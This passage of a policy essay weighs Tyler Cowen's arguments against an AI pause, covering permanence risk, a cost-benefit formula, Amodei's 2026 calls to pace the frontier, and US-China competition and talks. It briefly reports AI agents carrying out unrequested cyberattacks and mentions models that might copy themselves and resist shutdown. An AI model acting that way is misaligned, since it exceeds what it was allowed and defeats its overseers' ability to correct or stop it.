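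David Manheim, who supported a moratorium, was not persuaded that a policy would stay in place indefinitely if everyone agreed it was irrelevant. Alexander was less sure that such a policy would be lifted. He wrote that people a century ago would have been surprised to learn that California could effectively ban building houses.

The claim that a pause would be permanent is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody could enforce it. Belrose expected enforcement to get harder every year as hardware became cheaper, and progress abroad to create pressure to lift the pause. A pause this hard to enforce will not hold AI back forever. Cowen can reply that it might bind American companies for decades while binding nobody else, which would combine the harms of a permanent pause with those of an unenforceable one.

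Nobody in the debate was willing to argue for a simple six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. They preferred designs that better specified when the pause should end. One, which Alexander called a surgical pause, was to wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, and then pause for as long as the careful developers' lead allows. If their rivals are two years behind, the pause lasts slightly under two years. It ends when the rivals catch up, whether or not anyone has proved anything, and a single leading lab could do it without a law. But it may be that nobody recognises the right moment to start or knows how big the lead is.

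Manheim wanted governments to pause frontier training only until they had set up an agency to examine new models. This pause would have a clear end, because anyone could see whether the agency had opened. But Barnett cites American nuclear power, which has had a comparable agency since 1975, as an example of a technology that is banned in practice. The risk of a permanent halt would therefore come from the agency instead of the pause. Barnett was nevertheless willing to consider a licensing system.

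### How much the risk of permanence matters

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much of Cowen's case depends on this risk. Let r be the amount by which a six-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe, V the loss in a catastrophe, D the cost of six months' delay, q the chance that the pause becomes permanent, and W the loss if it does. The pause is worth having if

r × V > D + q × W.

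Suppose V is 100, D is 0.5 and W is 60. If the pause is certain to end on time, q is zero, and the pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than half a percentage point. If q is 5%, the right-hand side becomes 0.5 + 3, and the pause has to cut the risk by more than 3.5 points. The 5% chance that the pause never ends accounts for six-sevenths of that threshold. At 10%, the bottom of Barnett's range, the threshold is 6.5 points. That figure is too high, however, because Barnett was counting bans that arrive by any route, and q should include only the extra chance created by this pause.

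Without q, Cowen would have to show that a six-month pause would cut the risk by less than half a percentage point. He wrote that a delay "would accomplish very little", but his radical uncertainty makes such a precise figure hard for him to defend. Mowshowitz agreed that the direct effect would be small, but he wanted the pause because it would lay the groundwork for later cooperation. Groundwork that makes a later slowdown easier also makes an endless one easier, so r and q probably rise together.

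The value of W depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. If 60 counts only AI's lost benefits, W should be smaller, because a permanent halt also prevents the catastrophe. At Alexander's 33% risk, preventing it is worth 33, which reduces the net loss to 27 and the hurdle, with q still at 5%, to about 1.9 points. At a 60% risk, the lost benefits and the avoided catastrophe cancel out. Above that, the chance that a pause becomes permanent counts in its favour, which is why Yudkowsky could ask for the outcome Cowen was warning about.

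### Slowing down in 2026

No pause followed the letter. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, published in August 2026, the technology writer M.G. Siegler thought the leading labs looked like racing drivers under a caution flag, but noted that there was no formal agreement to pause or slow down. A month earlier, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, and wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do it today. Their assessment is close to Cowen's complaint of 2023, although they want the option to slow down.

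On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He did not propose a pause, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also thought that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He compared the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the terms of the illustration, he thinks r was tiny in 2023 and is large now. That supports Cowen's claim that a delay would have accomplished little, but not his case against slowing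 down later.

Amodei set out three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators' access is to be permanent. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) collects rivals' responses from the same day. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no promises.

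By November, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had recommended similar steps in an Accord on Super Intelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He wrote that Anthropic had taken its own first steps in this direction. A limit binding every company would still need an act of Congress, so Cowen's question about how Congress performs remains relevant. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

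Some of the criticism of Amodei used public choice reasoning without calling it that. Ben Thompson, who analyses the technology business, allowed in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that the wish to slow down might be sincere, but added that slowing down would also be strategically useful to the leading labs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, and Karpf replied that those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Karpf also argued that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn will sooner or later apply for the engineers' jobs. Cowen would recognise the reasoning, but Karpf concludes from it that government should do more.

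Politicians have so far shown little of the eagerness to prolong a slowdown that Cowen predicted. In *Roundup #88*, Smith (2026) lists the Trump administration, which worries about economic growth, first among the main opponents of slowing down, and investors second. This is weak evidence against Cowen, because he was predicting what happens once a pause has begun. But it does suggest that q depends a good deal on who is in office.

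Cowen does not appear to have answered Amodei's essay directly. He had already taken the other side in March in a Free Press column, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", where he warned against the government slowing AI in America when the country's enemies would not slow their own.

### The statement Cowen signed

Cowen has never argued for doing nothing. He has paid for some alignment research through Emergent Ventures, and in July 2026 he signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's statement on AI, *We Must Act Now*. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Ryan Bourne, introducing a Cato Institute podcast about the statement, named Cowen alongside Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz, who rarely sign the same things.

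In the three-paragraph statement, the signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They say this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. They conclude that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" so that it complements people and benefits society. They do not call for a pause or slowdown, and do not mention extinction.

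Several economists who share Cowen's liking for markets refused to support the open letter on AI. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author, objected in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* to building guardrails before anyone knows what the effects will be, and reminded readers of the 2023 call for a pause. John Cochrane, Bourne's guest on the podcast, asked which market failure the guardrails were supposed to fix and how their designers would avoid the usual failures of regulation. Noah Smith wrote on Noahpinion that he declined to sign because the letter did not specify any actions.

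Cowen had asked FLI almost the same questions. The statement, like the letter, doesn't address public choice, and it is vaguer about what anyone should do. It would do less harm than the letter if it were wrong, because nothing has to stop while economists study the problem and there is no pause for politicians to extend. But guardrails can become permanent too, and American nuclear construction stalled without anyone announcing a pause.

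## China and American national security

Cowen thinks the United States would lose ground to China even if Congress ran a pause well and ended it on time. He gave this argument only a few sentences in the March essay, but he evidently thought it important. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference, reports in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* that Cowen complained that Alexander and Mowshowitz had not addressed it.

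### The steps of the argument

Cowen wrote that Americans "are right now the AI leaders" and that AI might extend American hegemony "just a bit more", which he considered critically important. He associated that hegemony with the physical safety Americans have enjoyed throughout his life. He asked whether Americans should wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and said he saw no case for doing so. The strength of the argument's six steps depends on whether China pauses too.

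| Step | Kind of claim | If only America pauses | If China pauses too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States leads in AI | Fact | True at first, less so each month | Stays true if both stop where they are |
| The lead prolongs American power | Forecast | Weaker, because the lead shrinks | The lead remains, but new AI adds nothing to it |
| American power is worth prolonging for the safety it brings | Value judgement, partly resting on fact | Unaffected | Unaffected |
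| A pause binds only those who keep it | Fact | Holds in full | Matters only if someone cheats or stays out |
| Waiting risks a "more Chinese" alignment problem, which would be worse | Forecast and value judgement | Holds if the pause outlasts the lead | Fails unless China cheats |
| No international agreement is available | Political forecast | Explains why America would be alone | False by assumption |

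The second step is a forecast about a radical technology, which Cowen says nobody can make. The third step is addressed to Americans, and a reader in Brazil or India may not share it. Aschenbrenner offers a reason with broader appeal. He grew up in Berlin, with one parent from each side of the Wall, and fears that a totalitarian state with the best AI could dominate everyone else.

Cowen never explains what a "more Chinese" alignment problem would be. He may mean that Chinese developers would take less care, or that their systems would serve the Communist Party faithfully. Careless development is dangerous wherever it happens, and Cowen gives no evidence that American companies are more careful. If Chinese systems did serve the Party faithfully, somebody would have solved the alignment problem, and the danger would instead be what the Chinese government does with those systems.

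His evidence against international cooperation is also thin. He pointed out that governments could not revive the WTO, get the UN to function or end the war in Ukraine. The WTO and the UN need agreement among well over a hundred countries, whereas a limit on the largest training runs would at first need only the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union reached several nuclear agreements while they were enemies.

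Aschenbrenner reaches the same conclusion with a better argument. He argues that arms control lasts when nobody can gain much by cheating. In the 1980s each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a few secret ones would have changed little. AI chips and algorithms improve so quickly that if the main developers stopped, someone else could soon overtake them. This is a serious objection to a long pause, but a weaker one to a short pause, because a cheat would have less time to get ahead.

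### How much of the lead a pause would use up

FLI addressed its letter to all AI labs, including Chinese ones, so it nominally sought a shared pause. But it set the same limit for every lab, the level of GPT-4, and the three companies that Mowshowitz thought could exceed it within six months were all American or American-owned. Chinese labs could have obeyed the letter and still spent the six months catching up to GPT-4. To preserve the American lead, each country would have to stop where it stood, and China would have little reason to sign a treaty that kept it in second place.

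Mowshowitz thought a six-month pause would barely reduce America's lead over China. Whether he was right depends on how long the lead was. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to 14. If China kept up its pace while American progress stopped, a six-month pause would cut a 14-month lead to eight months and a seven-month lead to one. If the lead were four months, China would end up two months ahead.

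That arithmetic probably overstates the loss. Chinese labs improve their models partly by distillation, training them on the answers of a stronger model, and during a pause they would have no new American models to distil. American labs could also keep collecting data and improving their software, then make up some of the lost time afterwards. Still, "barely" is accurate only if the lead is near the top of Epoch AI's range.

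More recent reports measure the gap in ways that are hard to compare. In April 2026, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gave Stanford's figure of 2.7% for the difference between the best models. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October and called that the lowest on record. But in late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

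These reports can all be right, because a difference of a few per cent in test scores may take months to close. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Cowen's first step therefore still holds, but America's lead over China is a matter of months. America could probably slow down for a few weeks without losing that lead, but a unilateral pause of a year would very likely end it.

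### Aschenbrenner's third way

Aschenbrenner accepts most of this argument. He expects artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the intellectual work of a human, to be the most powerful weapon ever made, and asks readers to imagine 100 million of the world's smartest researchers helping to build a bioweapon. He concludes that the United States must beat China but must also be able to control what it builds, and in 2023 he thought researchers were not on track to do so.

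Aschenbrenner draws his evidence from history, as Cowen had asked. He recalls Cold War false alarms, such as when a flock of geese nearly set off the early-warning system. He argues that a weapon that may go off by itself is no asset to its owner, so a lead in AI is worth having only if alignment keeps up with it. His argument doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom, or even Alexander's 33% estimate. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 5% over the next 20 years and found that frightening enough.

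Aschenbrenner proposed a third way, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines. The government had paid for vaccines that made lockdowns less necessary, instead of arguing over how much to lock down. He wanted billion-dollar alignment projects staffed by the best machine-learning researchers, with private funding if the government was not capable of it. The labs would let independent auditors test each powerful model before release. If a model could build bioweapons, or copy itself across the internet and resist shutdown, the lab would hold it back until it passed safety checks.

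He opposed the six-month pause because he expected labs to spend it preparing a bigger training run, and he thought alignment research was going too badly for the extra time to help much. He also worried that raising the alarm over the models of 2023, which posed no imminent catastrophic threat, would make people less likely to believe later warnings. America had only a limited lead over China and could use it only once, so he wanted to save it for a time when there was credible evidence of danger and research that could benefit from a pause.

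The plan could itself lead to a pause. If a model fails the checks and nobody knows how to fix it, the company has to hold it back until the problem is solved, while China continues, and Cowen's argument then applies in full. Aschenbrenner answers that the American lead is a buffer, giving the country time to use for safety when needed, much as in the surgical pause that Alexander later described. Cowen values the lead for the power it brings, which would make using it up on safety a loss. Aschenbrenner's view implies that a country wastes part of the lead's value if it never uses it.

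### Safety rules short of a pause

Most safety policies would reduce America's lead over China far less than a pause would. Scott Alexander made this point in a late 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated that America had about ten times as much computing power as China, and that the safety rules then under discussion would add about 1% to the cost of training a model. That would cut a tenfold advantage to about 9.9. Selling China advanced chips could reduce the advantage much more.

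This is a good reply to anyone who cites China as an argument against testing and disclosure rules. It does not support the FLI letter's six-month pause, which would delay the next model by about six months however little time other rules take. The estimate also covers only rules that let work continue. If a test result can stop a release, as in Aschenbrenner's plan, the delay depends on how often that happens.

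### How Cowen's position has changed

Cowen still opposes slowing down, but he now gives less weight to two of his own steps.

In April 2025 Cowen argued that Chinese AI extends American influence. According to TBPN Digest, a technology news digest, he said that leading Chinese systems such as DeepSeek and Manus are built on American foundations, so a Chinese government that relies on them also absorbs Western ways of thinking. In his view, Beijing can censor what a model says about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, but it can't remove the underlying reasoning without making the model much dumber.

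That makes a "more Chinese" alignment problem less alarming than it sounded in 2023, at least where the systems' values are concerned. But it doesn't change who controls the systems, and China could still use a model with American values to plan a blockade of Taiwan.

In February 2026, Jake Sullivan, who had been President Biden's national security adviser, and his former deputy Jon Finer asked Cowen about the theory that whoever first reaches some threshold of AI capability gains a decisive advantage (Sullivan and Finer 2026, *AI With a Western Soul*). Cowen rejected it. He did not believe AI would ever improve itself at great speed without human steering, and in the scenarios he thought most likely, China stayed about a year behind. He gave a 10% chance that the Communist Party would find AI too subversive and abandon it. Even a clear American lead, he said, would give the United States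 a window of only two or three years in which it could be sure of defending Taiwan. He predicted that it would "just sit on" that window, as it had when it alone had the atomic bomb, and that China would catch up "at a higher level of destructiveness".

Sullivan, who also doubts the theory, pointed out that its supporters would use the window to sabotage Chinese AI. "Good luck with that," Cowen replied, because China could simply disconnect its systems. The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, similarly asks people who want to race what use there is in reaching advanced AI first if they then stand by while their rival catches up.

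Cowen's answer weakens his case against a short pause. If a lead of several years would achieve so little, losing a few months of it cannot be a disaster. He can reply that falling behind is worse than failing to stay far ahead, and he told Sullivan and Finer that a Chinese edge would make him "extremely uncomfortable". This is coherent if China would exploit a lead that America would waste. Cowen expects China to move on Taiwan in some way, so he may well believe this, but he has not said so explicitly. His premise about self-improvement also looks less certain since September, when Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If he is right, a few months' lead would be worth more, and also more dangerous if nobody could control the systems.

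He has been more consistent on export controls. In 2025 he thought it worth trying to keep advanced chips from China even if the effect was uncertain. In 2026 he told Sullivan and Finer, who had helped design the controls, that he had supported the policy from the start and would keep it, though its value was fading. "Limited gains are better than no gains," he said. A supporter of a pause could say the same about a treaty that only partly works. Controls that slow China also give America more time to spend on safety, and, like most plans for enforcing a pause, they depend on tracking chips.

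The Free Press then published Cowen's "How to Lose the AI Arms Race" on 15 March 2026. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen argued that America would lose its lead if it slowed AI down or nationalised it. He said private companies had built the best models, even in China, and a government could not pay what their researchers earn. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a moratorium on AI data centres, so Cowen had a current proposal to argue against.

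The column ends with a worry absent from the 2023 essay. In the extract he posted on Marginal Revolution as *The AI arms race* (2026), Cowen wrote that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". He meant the US government, and gave the Vietnam War as an example of what it can do when too little restrains it. He therefore wants accelerated development along with some of the anti-war suspicion of the 1960s. This substantially changes the value judgement in his third step, since in 2023 he treated longer American dominance as simply a benefit and he now thinks it needs scrutiny.

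### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Cowen's claim that cooperation was not an option described early 2023 fairly but now needs qualifying. At a Beijing summit in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials thought the talks would give Washington useful insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. In September, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would count. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments confirmed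 the channel, but the summit brought no major breakthrough.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement, and that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Four days before he spoke, the Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions again, this time including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

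None of these agreements limits how powerful a model either country may train, but they show that the two governments can agree on something about AI while competing over it, which is more than Cowen conceded. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that if the US government is serious about slowing down, it must also make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

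In November the United States resisted global AI rules more openly than China did. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. Xi gives up little by offering this, since the country that is behind gains most from limits on the leader. He would have to accept inspections of Chinese data centres, or something equally intrusive, before an American president could safely rely on his offer. But Cowen's March column assumed that America's rivals would refuse to slow down, and Washington has not yet tested that assumption by proposing a joint limit to Beijing.
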